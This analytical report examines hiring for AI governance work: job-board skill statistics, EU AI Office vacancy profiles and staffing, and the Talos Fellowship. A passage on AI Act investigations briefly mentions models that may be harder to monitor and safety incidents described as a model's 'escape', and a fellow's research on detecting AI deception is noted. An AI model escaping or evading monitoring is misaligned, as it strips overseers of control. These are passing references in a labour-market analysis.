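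The analyst concluded that there was strong demand for people who combine skills, often from very different areas. The postings averaged about 1.65 skill tags each. If every posting had between one and three tags, about a third to two-thirds had more than one, so many employers want more than one kind of skill. But a common skill will often appear alongside others simply because it is common. For example, the analyst noted that almost half of the policy postings also asked for research, but that is only slightly more than the 43% of all postings that did.

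A fairer test is to compare how often each pair of tags appears together with how often it would by chance. If two tags were unrelated, the expected share of postings with both would be the product of their separate shares. For research and policy, that is 43.0% × 24.4%, or 10.5%.

| Pair | Actual share | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and policy | 11.3% | 10.5% | 1.1 |
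| Research and software engineering | 9.9% | 8.9% | 1.1 |
| Software engineering and information security | 6.3% | 3.9% | 1.6 |
| Research and information security | 5.3% | 8.0% | 0.7 |
| Operations and management | 4.2% | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| Research and management | 4.1% | 6.0% | 0.7 |
| Policy and management | 3.0% | 3.4% | 0.9 |

Employers ask for research and policy skills together more often than any other pair, but barely more often than chance would predict. They ask for operations and management together clearly more often than chance would predict, and for policy and management together slightly less often.

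The test is somewhat biased against finding combinations, because postings have so few tags. If every posting had exactly one, research and policy would never appear together, however many jobs needed both. Unrelated tags with these frequencies would produce about 1.16 pairs per posting, but with an average of 1.65 tags and a maximum of three, there can't be more than 0.97. Reaching that limit would require about a third of the postings to have three tags and the rest to have one. The right benchmark for research and policy is therefore perhaps 9% or a little lower. The actual figure of 11.3% suggests a modest preference for people who can do both.

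Even so, a job with both tags may not need a generalist. The research tag covers policy research as well as technical research, so a think-tank job studying regulation could have both tags and require little knowledge of machine learning. The combination of research and software engineering tags is even less informative, since machine-learning researchers normally write code.

Postings that combine policy with software engineering, information security or operations would be better evidence of demand for generalists. By chance alone, each of these pairs would appear in 166 to 185 postings. Each probably appears in fewer than 104, the count for the smallest of the analyst's eight most common pairs, because none of them is on that list. The small number of tags explains part of this shortfall, but probably not all of it.

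So there is little sign here that employers often want someone with two full professions, one of them in policy. This is compatible with the interviews. The official's adviser in the hacking example needs enough technical knowledge to understand a success rate and ask a sensible question about it, but not so much that the job would be tagged as software engineering. Many policy employers may want depth in policy and a working knowledge of AI.

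### Charities combine, governments divide

Combining all employers' postings can also create a pattern that few of the employers share. Across the whole job board, software engineering and information security appear together 1.6 times as often as expected. At the six AI companies the analyst examined, they appear together in 20% of postings, against an expected 19%. Most of the apparent link seems to arise because these companies ask for each skill often.

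Research and policy show the reverse. The overall figure is close to chance, but employers differ a good deal.

| Employer | Postings | Research | Policy | Both | Both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 46.6% | 29.8% | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| Universities | 229 | 85.6% | 22.3% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54.4% | 39.1% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
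| Other public institutions | 171 | 40.4% | 74.9% | 22.8% | 30.2% |

Non-governmental organisations ask for research and policy skills together more often than expected by chance. Public institutions do so less often, and the gap is largest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It seems to hire researchers for some posts and policy staff for others. The limited tags could explain some of the gap, but they apply equally to the non-governmental organisations.

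This fits the size of the employers. A small think tank can rarely afford a specialist for each task, while the AI Office has a separate profile for each profession. A student who hopes to do both kinds of work might therefore find a small think tank more suitable than a regulator, at least at first.

### What leaders need

The analyst also examined 349 leadership posts at 142 organisations, selecting them by words in the job title such as "head", "director", "chief" and "founder". Management was the most common tag, at 52.4%, followed by operations at 35.5%, policy at 33.8% and strategy at 27.2%. Only 8.6% were tagged research and 2.9% software engineering. The analyst had expected more demand for technical backgrounds and concluded that turning researchers into leaders was probably the wrong approach.

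Leadership postings account for 73 of the 153 postings tagged with both operations and management, which explains much of the link between the two. Within the leadership group, the two tags appear together in 20.9% of postings, only slightly more than the 18.6% expected by chance. Employers hiring for leadership roles thus typically ask for some mixture of management, operations, policy and strategy, and no one combination stands out.

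The low figure for research is harder to interpret, because the tags record only what 80,000 Hours considers the most important skills for a job. Nearly half of these jobs for heads, directors and chiefs don't have the management tag either, although most of them presumably involve managing someone. Similarly, a charity might well refuse to appoint a director who couldn't follow its research, even if the job had no research tag. The analyst made a similar point and advised against reading too much into the number.

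The tags also miss the rare mix of management experience, context and commitment that employers want in senior staff, because the board has no tag for knowledge of AI risk. One expert interviewed for *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, would accept several years less management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategic questions, such as how to budget if very powerful AI may arrive soon.

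A chief of staff, for example, can be asked to manage a chief executive's inbox, run a hiring round and draft public statements. None of these tasks is especially technical, but the chief of staff has to predict how the executive would handle them and eventually do them with little supervision. Someone who has run a busy office for ten years may be excellent at the practical part and still draft a statement that commits the organisation to a position it doesn't hold. This post might have just two tags on the job board, for operations and management.

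### Reading the whole advert

Full adverts show more combinations of skills than tags do. In January 2026, Pour Demain, a think tank that works in Brussels and Switzerland, was recruiting an *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead*. The role involved leading four or five people, working on how the EU carries out the AI Act, and coordinating the think tank's part in a Swiss AI summit expected in 2027. The advert required a record of managing teams, a professional background in AI safety or governance, the ability to turn analysis into politically realistic proposals, and skill at explaining technical material to different audiences. It listed fluent German and French as a plus.

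The School for Moral Ambition asked for at least six years' experience, some of it in policy in Brussels or a European capital, and relationships with officials and journalists. Its technical requirement was much lower: "an interest in AI", including a rough idea of how companies train the most advanced systems. This supports the idea that such employers want deep skill in one area and some knowledge of the others.

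Both organisations also encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every requirement. Some of the listed requirements are therefore preferences, but readers can't tell from an advert which ones the employer would drop first. Accepting candidates who meet three of four requirements is sensible if the employer knows which three matter. Otherwise, each interviewer may reject candidates for lacking a different one.

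Larger studies of full adverts come mostly from neighbouring fields in the United States. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) analysed 1,143 adverts for jobs in privacy, a profession that has long worked between lawyers and engineers. It found a mix of legal, technical and interpersonal requirements across job types. About half of the adverts mentioned artificial intelligence, and some employers had added it to an existing role, so that a "Global Privacy Counsel" became a "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". If European employers do the same, some AI policy work will go to lawyers and compliance managers who have never thought of themselves as working in AI policy.

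Counting words has the opposite weakness to counting tags. The researchers' program found 1,030 mentions of communication and 784 of leadership, but it couldn't distinguish real requirements from stock phrases. It found only 96 mentions of the programming language Python, which may be more informative because few employers mention Python unless the job requires it. Yener and colleagues also warn that it's impossible to tell from an advert what happens afterwards. The employer may find someone who matches it, lower its expectations or discover that hardly anyone fits the description.

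*AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering about 4.5 million American postings for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023, of which 367,439 involved AI governance. It measured how distinctive each skill was by dividing the share of governance postings that asked for it by the share of all postings that did, the same ratio as in the table of pairs above. Regulatory, data and management skills were disproportionately common in governance postings. Governance jobs involved less research and more project management than jobs in AI ethics.

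Part of this result follows from the method. The researchers found the governance jobs by searching for terms such as "compliance", "risk management" and "stakeholder engagement", so those jobs were likely to ask for regulatory and management skills. Financial specialists had the highest share of governance postings of any occupation, which suggests that many of the jobs were in corporate compliance. The study is good evidence that large companies want people who can connect technical systems to rules, but it is less useful to a charity hiring someone to brief members of the European Parliament.

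### Which jobs the board leaves out

The 80,000 Hours job board lists only publicly advertised jobs that its staff think could do a lot of good. According to the board's guide, staff normally spend less than a minute on each job when the organisation and type of role are familiar. Many tags therefore probably reflect a quick judgement, and a job's secondary requirements are the easiest to miss.

80,000 Hours' priorities also affect how many jobs of each kind appear on its board. According to its article *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, the number of jobs needing policy skills rose after mid-2023, around the time the organisation moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings. Governments were also becoming more interested in AI then, so the increase may well reflect real demand, but the two causes can't be separated using the job counts. Employers also often want people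 with decades of experience without advertising for them, according to the same article, so the 349 leadership posts are probably a small and unrepresentative share of the senior jobs that organisations filled.

The number of postings can also differ from the number of vacancies, because an employer may advertise one job twice or hire three people through one advert. And a skill that appears in few postings may still be hard to find. The analyst suggested that the field probably doesn't need to attract more lawyers or finance staff, since legal and financial skills each appeared in just over 1% of postings. But a charity that can't find the one finance manager it needs has a serious problem, even if it advertises for ten researchers in the same year.

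The gaps are worst for Europe. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that jobs outside the United States and Britain may be underrepresented, and that it is less able to find and assess vacancies in other languages, so it could easily miss one at a French or Polish ministry. Of the 386 public-sector postings, 215 came from the UK AI Security Institute. A third of the institute's posts required software engineering, compared with 11.7% at the other public institutions, only some of which were in the EU.

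Leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours in 2025 said that European citizens who know the AI field were among the hardest people to hire, but the job board has too few European adverts to test this. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found "close to zero" public information about what policy and governance organisations need. The best available evidence of what European regulators look for is probably in the AI Office's vacancy notices, which set out the qualifications and experience applicants must have.

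## How the EU AI Office recruits

The EU AI Office is large enough to hire different people for different professions, and it mostly does. Its vacancy notices therefore give a good idea of how much breadth an employer wants from one person when colleagues can provide the other skills.

### Technologists first, operations staff later

The European Commission started recruiting technology specialists and administrative assistants for the AI Office in March 2024, before the Office had begun work. That round and another in July produced 27 technology specialists, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In December 2024 the Commission looked for legal and policy officers.

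In July 2026, shortly before the Office gained its enforcement powers, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced another call, this time for contract agents, who work for the EU on fixed-term contracts and don't have to pass the competition for permanent officials. The Office expects to hire about 40 during 2027, if the budget allows, all to help enforce the AI Act as technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists or paralegals. The table also includes an administrative assistant, whom the Commission sought that same summer (European Commission, 2026), and a team leader, whom it sought a year earlier (European Commission, 2025).

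| Post | Main work | Education and experience required | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | Evaluate models, investigate possible breaches, monitor new risks | University degree in any subject, with skills in at least one listed area | Function group IV |
| Legal officer | Investigate possible breaches, help write guidelines and secondary legislation | Law degree, plus two years' relevant experience with a master's or three with a bachelor's | Function group IV |
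| Operations specialist | Track dealings with AI companies, prepare briefings, organise meetings, improve procedures | University degree in any subject, with experience of coordination, projects or processes | Function group IV |
| Paralegal | Draft documents, keep case files and deadlines, sort evidence | Relevant post-secondary diploma and two years' experience | Function group III |
| Administrative assistant | Keep records, schedule meetings, help with recruitment | Relevant post-secondary diploma and two years' experience | Function group III |
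| Team leader (2025) | Lead lawyers, policy officers and technical experts | Master's in law and five years' legal experience, four of them leading or coordinating | AD5 to AD12 |

None of these notices includes a salary. In a separate advert for a legal officer, the European Commission (2026) says that a contract agent's grade depends on professional experience, and that expatriate and family allowances may add to the salary. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's postings in autumn 2025, with little tax to pay. That range covers several ranks, so we can't tell from it what an operations specialist earns.

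Technology, legal and operations specialists all belong to function group IV, so people with equally long careers should earn roughly the same in all three jobs. But AI safety charities typically pay technical staff more than other staff, so the Office's pay scale is probably more attractive to a good project manager than to a good machine-learning engineer.

The July 2026 call has no profile for policy officers, so a policy analyst has to apply under another profile. The chosen candidates will still work alongside policy experts. The Office may already have enough policy officers, or it may now need people for investigations more than for writing rules.

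### Breadth inside the technical posts

"Technology specialist" covers ten kinds of work. One specialist might protect a model's weights from theft, while another, a social scientist, might run surveys on how AI affects society. Others forecast what AI will be able to do or study the supply of chips.

A few of the ten need considerable breadth. Technical project managers coordinate people from several disciplines and see complex AI projects through. Audit and compliance specialists check models against legal requirements. Risk-area specialists combine an understanding of AI with expertise in a risk such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Any of these three could be a generalist role under another title, and the project manager's job is close to a coordinator's.

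The Commission also wants some breadth from applicants for other roles. It asks technology specialists to be able to explain complex technical ideas clearly, and counts knowledge of EU policy, law or regulatory supervision in their favour. Legal officers must already know the legal problems that AI raises. Full job adverts from think tanks and charities suggested the same pattern.

Qualifications listed as assets in a job notice may have little effect on who gets the job. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that most people in the Office's AI safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They may also have knowledge of other fields.

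### The operations specialist

The operations specialist is the role in the call closest to what AI safety charities call a generalist. This person sorts incoming messages from AI companies, follows up on unanswered questions and tracks the status of each exchange. They also write briefings for senior officials, organise meetings, and may help with contracts and document management. The Commission suggests a background in coordinating enforcement, managing projects or improving administrative processes.

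The Commission considers an understanding of AI policy or technology an asset for the operations specialist but does not require it, though a charity probably would. It does not need to, because scientists and lawyers will interpret a company's answers, while the operations specialist makes sure that they arrive, reach the right people and get a reply. This fits the residency organiser's view that programme managers need less context in large organisations.

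Still, some of the work requires technical judgement. The Commission wants operations specialists to notice missed deadlines and inconsistencies in correspondence. Any careful reader would notice if a company mentioned one incident in September and two in November. But if one letter refers to a "research preview" and the next to a "checkpoint" (a version of a model saved during training), someone who doesn't know the terms may not think to ask whether they are the same model. An interviewer could test this by giving candidates two such letters and asking what they would query, and with whom.

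Charities often give recruitment, too, to generalists who know the field well. At the AI Office, the new administrative assistant may support the recruitment strategy for the whole enforcement team and help organise the screening of applications. A diploma and two years of administrative experience are enough to qualify for the post. A selection panel chooses the candidates, so the assistant needs to understand the procedure more than the technology. But if the panel members are busy with investigations, the assistant's part in the screening could matter a good deal.

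### A team leader who must be a lawyer

The 2025 team-leader post requires the most of one person. The Commission described it as combining "high-level legal expertise with managerial duties and cross-disciplinary coordination". The leader would supervise lawyers, policy officers and technical experts working on high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices, and on how the AI Act fits with existing product-safety law. The leader would also oversee legislative drafting, lead groups of national representatives, deal with standards bodies and represent the Office abroad.

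Candidates needed at least five years' experience in each of four areas: EU legislation, analysis of complex technical issues, product-safety law and representing organisations at high-level events. They could have gained this experience at the same time, so five years might be enough, but few people will have done all four. The Commission also hoped for a doctorate, experience in three product sectors and involvement in writing European standards.

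The terms for outsiders were modest. The advertised grades ran from AD5 to AD12, but someone from outside the EU institutions would normally start at AD5, the lowest grade for administrators. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7 if the job justified it, and AD8 only in very exceptional circumstances. The first contract would last one to three years and could be extended once, by up to two years. Existing officials and people who had passed an EU competition had priority, so the Commission would turn to an outsider only if none of them was the best fit for the post.

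So the Office does want breadth in one person, at least when that person has to lead a mixed team. It expects to find that breadth in a lawyer who has learned to manage, probably one who already works for the EU. An engineer with ten years' experience of running technical teams couldn't apply, even though the Commission filed the vacancy under information technology. The restriction is sensible for this job, because much of the work is supervising legal drafting. But the team deals with products rather than general-purpose models, so the vacancy is weak evidence about who should lead an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic.

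### Inside a case team

Technology specialists and legal officers work in what the Commission calls multidisciplinary case teams to investigate possible breaches of the AI Act, sometimes with national authorities. Paralegals organise the evidence and maintain the case file. Operations specialists handle communication with the company under investigation.

The Office's current inquiries illustrate how this might work. After its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic in November with further questions about their safety incidents. According to a report by the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had had effects, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices.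 It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Even counting the incidents takes both an engineer and a lawyer. The engineer can tell whether three alarms in one night came from one escape or three, and the lawyer has to decide which of them count as serious incidents that the company had a duty to report. The places affected matter mainly to the lawyer, who must connect the case to the EU. A security specialist can judge whether the company's new safeguards would have stopped the earlier break-in. The question about monitoring is for people who study the models themselves, but a lawyer has to decide whether a company that can't monitor its model properly has reduced the risk enough.

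The call contains no post whose main duty is to turn a technical finding into a legal argument. The operations specialist can see that the security assessment is late, and the technical project manager can move people to finish it, but the technologist and the lawyer are supposed to connect the finding to the law together. That is why the Commission asks technologists to explain things clearly and lawyers to know something about AI. If they fail to understand each other, the problem will probably end up with a head of unit who has many other cases.

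The Office's structure could make this harder, because its AI safety staff and its regulation and compliance staff belong to separate units. The July call partly addresses this by recruiting for both units at once. The Office places people according to their strengths and its own needs, so a lawyer could join the safety unit.

It is too early to tell how well the teams work. The operations specialists sought in the July call will arrive only in 2027, so existing staff have to coordinate the Office's first big cases until then. The timing makes it fairly clear that the Commission thought it lacked people to manage cases, since it advertised for them when the cases were about to begin, after recruiting engineers and lawyers to prepare for enforcement.

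### How many people enforce the Act

Just before enforcement began, newspapers reported the Office's staff as either 145 or 36. The smaller number comes from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and refers to the unit that evaluates models. Soares counted 38 people in the AI safety team the same month, and Virkkunen put the AI safety unit at over 40. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times estimate of about 40 from September. The four smaller figures almost certainly count the same unit, and different dates or the inclusion of staff on different contracts could explain the small differences.

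| Date | Number | Who it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 145 | The whole Office, including people who promote research and innovation | Soares |
| July 2026 | 72 | AI safety (38) and regulation and compliance (34) | Soares |
| July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| September 2026 | About 40 | The AI safety unit | New York Times, through Uuk |

The figure of 72 is probably the most useful for judging the Office's capacity, since it covers the two units that the July call is meant to strengthen. It overstates the number of investigators, because the regulation unit also writes guidelines, works on standards and serves the board of national representatives, but 36 is too low because it leaves out the lawyers. If the Office hires 40 people in 2027 and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 112.

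The Associated Press reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), carried by ABC News, that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people", who would begin monitoring AI companies. These may be new recruits or the existing safety team of 38, so adding them to the 145 could count the same people twice.

*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a short Czech news item from September, reports that eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to have 160 staff by 2030. The item compares this with the team of 36, but doesn't name the signatories or specify which jobs the 160 would do. The signatories can't have meant the whole Office, which was already only 15 short of 160. They want staff numbers to more than quadruple if they meant the safety unit, or to slightly more than double from the present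 72 if they meant everyone who enforces the Act.

AI Founders concludes that a team this small will act on complaints and pick its cases selectively. That is plausible for general-purpose models, though national authorities will do much of the other enforcement. The letter on staffing is separate from one Uuk describes in November, in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to enforce the Act fully. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about, for example, computing power and test results, which would presumably also require more technical staff.

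The view that the Office is too small predates both letters. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in December 2024 that it had about 85 staff, only about 30 of them working on the Act. He wanted more than 200 people implementing the rules within the next year. On the best comparable figure, the Office had about a third of that number by July 2026.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

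The Office has repeatedly grown more slowly than planned. *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society of Ireland, 2024) reported that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, but it took about two years to reach that size. According to Transformer, it had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to about 160, but in July 2026 it had 145.

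MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that in November 2025 the Office was planning to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a scheme in which companies can test AI systems under supervision. Some of those posts may be among the 40 in the July 2026 call, so adding the two figures could count some posts twice.

Transformer blames the AI Office's difficulty hiring on slow procedures, low pay and pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, thinks the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but can't compete with what AI experts earn elsewhere. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface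 says that Europe has few such experts, and that many move to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

Senior scientific posts took longest to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the head of the safety unit were both still vacant in autumn 2025. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, from the Centre for Future Generations, had criticised both vacancies when the Office was just over 100 days old. By August 2026 the European Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

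Risto Uuk, one of the people Transformer quotes on slow hiring, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wants strong enforcement and helps to fund Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses. But the complaint that hiring was slow doesn't rest on opinion alone, because the Office missed its staffing targets. It had still recruited some impressive people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute.

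Britain has found hiring easier. Its AI institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can pay above normal civil-service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It also started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because the institute has no equivalent law to enforce, but the two employers want many of the same researchers.

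Almost all these difficulties concern technical experts. Nobody quoted in Transformer mentions trouble finding project managers or people who can brief a commissioner. Journalists may not have asked, and the Office had not yet advertised for operations specialists. For now, though, the experience of Europe's main AI regulator is stronger evidence for a shortage of specialists than for a shortage of generalists.

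Hiring more staff may not be enough. According to Uuk, Voss complained in autumn 2026 that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-changing technology, and that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be. If investigations are slow because several people must approve every letter, another engineer won't help much, but a good operations specialist might if the Commission lets them change the procedure.

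### Applying with a mixed career

Every applicant for these jobs must be a citizen of an EU country. British and American candidates can therefore apply only if they also hold EU citizenship, however experienced they are. Applicants also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language (C1 on the European scale) and a satisfactory knowledge of another (B2), so an Irish engineer who speaks only English isn't eligible.

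The Commission particularly encourages applications from 14 countries that are underrepresented among its staff, including Germany, Poland, Ireland and Sweden. It reserves no posts for their nationals and promises to choose on merit. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing who spoke to Transformer, doubts that there is a firm rule about national balance but suspects that there is an unstated political wish for it.

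Degree requirements restrict people with mixed careers more than the notices' friendly tone suggests. Someone with a physics degree who has spent eight years on AI regulation may know the Act better than most lawyers, but can't become a legal officer. They could apply as a technology specialist, perhaps in audit or risk, or as an operations specialist. A self-taught programmer without a degree has fewer options, because function group IV normally requires at least three years of university. A school-leaving certificate and three years' relevant experience can be enough for function group III, though the paralegal notice requires a post-secondary diploma. Degrees from outside the EU count only if a member state recognises them, so anyone who studied in Britain or the United States should check this early.

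People who fit several profiles have to choose one, and the Commission advises them to pick the work that interests them most. A former engineer who now runs policy projects could plausibly apply as a technical project manager or an operations specialist. The project manager role would probably make better use of their engineering, and both roles have the same grade. A politics graduate with some knowledge of AI would have a stronger case as an operations specialist, unless they can design experiments or forecasts well enough to compete with the technologists.

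The Commission keeps application forms in a database and searches it when a post becomes free, so candidates don't apply for a particular vacancy. They must also register with the EU's personnel selection office and, if a unit is interested, pass a multiple-choice test and an interview. The call doesn't mention a work test of the kind that AI safety charities rely on, which is unfortunate for applicants whose CVs are hard to classify. Conflict-of-interest rules also apply and could affect someone who has recently advised an AI company.

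The first contract lasts one year and begins with nine months of probation, a considerable risk for someone with a secure job. It can be renewed, but six years is normally the maximum for this kind of contract across all the EU institutions. Staff who want to stay longer must find another type of post or pass a competition for permanent officials.

The limit also creates a problem for the Office. If it had 160 contract agents who all stayed for the full six years, it would have to replace about 27 a year, which is how many technology specialists it recruited in its first two rounds. Anyone who joined on such a contract in 2024 will reach the limit in 2030, when the open letter's signatories want the team to be at full strength. By then, an operations specialist who had followed the same AI companies from the start would know things about them that nobody had written down.

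## How Europe trains people for AI policy: the Talos Fellowship and other routes

The Talos Fellowship is meant to prepare people specifically for AI policy work. It offers an eight-week online course, a week in Brussels and, for many fellows, a paid placement of four to six months, usually at a think tank. The European Commission has taken trainees since 1960, but it prepares them for EU work in general.

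### How the EU Tech Policy Fellowship became Talos

The fellowship began at Training for Good, a charity that three founders started in 2021 with a $175,000 seed grant, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good*. Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* outlines plans for a first edition with six weeks of online study in summer 2022 and a week of workshops in Brussels. Fellows would then either spend about three months at a host organisation or get a month's support while they applied for jobs in EU institutions and party politics. Most stipends would be between €1,250 and €1,750 a month.

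The founders thought the hardest part of a policy career was getting the first job, and that many good candidates never applied because they lacked contacts, confidence or practice at writing applications. For the 2023 edition, Training for Good lengthened the placements to about five months, added a second week in Brussels and raised most stipends to between €1,750 and €2,250.

At the end of 2023 Training for Good decided to run two cohorts a year and turn the fellowship into a separate organisation, named Talos after the bronze giant who guarded Europa in Greek myth. To launch it, the charity advertised for an executive director and someone to run the fellowship. The person running the fellowship would earn €55,000 to €75,000 and would choose the fellows, update the course, look after the host organisations and perhaps teach. Applicants for that post needed strong project management skills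 and a good understanding of AI governance, while government experience was a bonus. The director's role was open-ended, and the last item in its list of duties was headed "Everything". A programme that trains people to work on policy therefore also creates jobs for the operators and field-builders whom charities say they can't find.

Applications to the Talos Fellowship rose from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for the spring 2025 cohort, according to Talos Network (2024). By then 66 people had completed the fellowship. One co-chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, another had founded a start-up working on the safety of AI chips, and others had joined the AI Office.

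### From application to placement

Applying for the spring 2026 Talos Fellowship would take up to five hours for someone who went through every stage, according to EU Bubble Jobs' *Talos Network is hiring a Talos Fellow (Trainee)*. Applicants first submitted a form and short essays. Shortlisted candidates did a 90-minute test task and a 30-minute automated interview, then spoke to a member of staff before Talos made its offers. A host organisation might also hold its own interview. Fellows who wanted a placement but didn't get one would still do the course and the week in Brussels.

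Applicants needed an undergraduate degree in any subject, though Talos was particularly interested in machine learning and public policy. It looked for people who could explain complicated ideas to different audiences and work well under pressure. Talos accepted only EU citizens for the first two editions. It now strongly prefers them, which makes sense because only they can apply for the AI Office's posts.

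The online course ran from late January to mid-March. It covered:

- what advanced AI may be able to do, and the main risks
- how the EU, the United States and China regulate it
- the EU's other digital laws
- computing infrastructure and industrial policy
- national security and export controls
- international bodies and the organisations that write technical standards
- the effects of AI on jobs and growth

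Each fellow also wrote a policy brief for publication. Employers surveyed by 80,000 Hours in 2025 strongly recommended that applicants publish their work, because it lets employers see what they can do.

The course's topic list doesn't include budgets, recruitment or project management, so the course prepares people for the translator's job rather than the operator's. Eight weeks of part-time reading could give an economist a working knowledge of AI, which is roughly what many European job adverts list, but won't make them a machine-learning engineer. It could also give an engineer a first idea of how the EU makes law.

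In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams (2025) describes taking the spring 2025 course alongside a PhD in AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, the fellows debated what it meant for technology policy and AI financing. In Brussels they heard from people at the AI Office and several advocacy groups, practised pitching a new policy and worked through the stages of EU lawmaking. Mason-Williams later wrote a paper on why policymakers need reproducible AI research, presented it at a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and began organising events for former fellows in London.

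That cohort had 20 places, so about 2% of applicants got in. Such strict selection makes Talos's later results harder to interpret, because the people it selects will often do well without the fellowship.

### Three fellows at one think tank

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, took on three Talos fellows in October 2025, and Talos paid for their placements. The centre's *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* describes their backgrounds, which have little in common.

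Thomas Van Damme joined the foresight team to work on scenarios for the future of AI. Van Damme had studied international relations, researched misinformation at the University of Antwerp and, before that, worked as a maritime archaeologist, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Thomas Van Damme*. Jonathan Jacqueminet, who had a background in economics and public policy, worked on the think tank's research and outreach on advanced AI.

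Zoe Tzifa-Kratira had two degrees in AI before joining the same team as Jacqueminet. The second included a thesis on how a model's inner workings develop during training and how well models withstand attacks, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Zoe Tzifa-Kratira*. Tzifa-Kratira now does almost exactly the translator's job, turning technical safety research into recommendations for policymakers that take account of who would have to act on them and what is politically realistic.

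The think tank now lists Van Damme as a foresight analyst and Tzifa-Kratira as an advanced AI researcher. Both seem to have stayed on after their placements, although fellows might also hold these titles during a placement.

At least two of the three had been working on AI before they joined Talos, so the fellowship may have helped them into policy jobs but didn't introduce them to the subject. Van Damme had completed another research fellowship and worked at the Safe AI Forum, studying how inspectors check source code as a possible model for verifying AI systems. Tzifa-Kratira had researched how to detect deception by AI models.

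### The Policy Leaders Programme

In 2026 Talos started a second programme, for experienced professionals, who often struggle to get through AI safety employers' hiring rounds. Talos first said it was for people with ten or more years' experience, but the final terms had two tracks, as advertised in Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026). People with at least eight years' experience who wanted to move into AI governance could apply for a 12-month placement, paid at €5,000 a month in Brussels. People with at least 12 years' experience who wanted to bring AI into their existing jobs could apply for training alone.

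Both groups would take an online course from 10 September to 22 October, at about ten hours a week, which is manageable alongside a full-time job. They would also spend a week in Brussels in early October and get individual mentoring and career coaching. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Policy Leaders Programme* gives the application deadline as 6 December 2026, but this is probably a misreading of 12 June, because the course would be over by December.

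The placements would deal with one of the main problems in hiring outsiders. An organisation that isn't sure about a lawyer with 15 years' experience and no background in AI could try them for a year at Talos's expense. But the lawyer would have to give up a secure job for a fixed term, and €60,000 a year could be a large pay cut for someone from a law firm or technology company.

Talos does not seem to have published results yet. The course ended in October, so a 12-month placement that began afterwards can't finish before autumn 2027. An earlier sign of the results will be how many people on the placement track find a host. If Talos also asked hosts after three months which strategic decisions they would trust the new person to make, it would have some of the first proper evidence on how long experienced people need to learn the field.

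Talos Network told donors in late 2025 that host organisations saw a lack of senior people as a major bottleneck in EU AI governance, but that the benefit of recruiting them was "still untested".

### Who pays

Talos expected to spend €2.5 million in 2026. It told donors that €20,000 would pay for a six-month junior placement and €50,000 for a 12-month senior one. But €5,000 a month comes to €60,000 over a year, even before employment costs, so €50,000 would not cover a senior placement at that rate. Hosts may contribute, or Talos may have raised the pay after making its estimate.

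Talos asked donors for €1,000 per fellow for the week in Brussels. A year earlier, it had put the cost of the whole event at $60,000, or $3,000 each for 20 people. The €1,000 may be the cost of adding one more person.

Most of Talos's money has come from Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* records one grant of $662,378. Relying so heavily on one funder is risky. In late 2024 Talos had only enough money to last until January 2025, and said it might have to pause its work if it couldn't raise much more. Conrad's appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, raised nothing.

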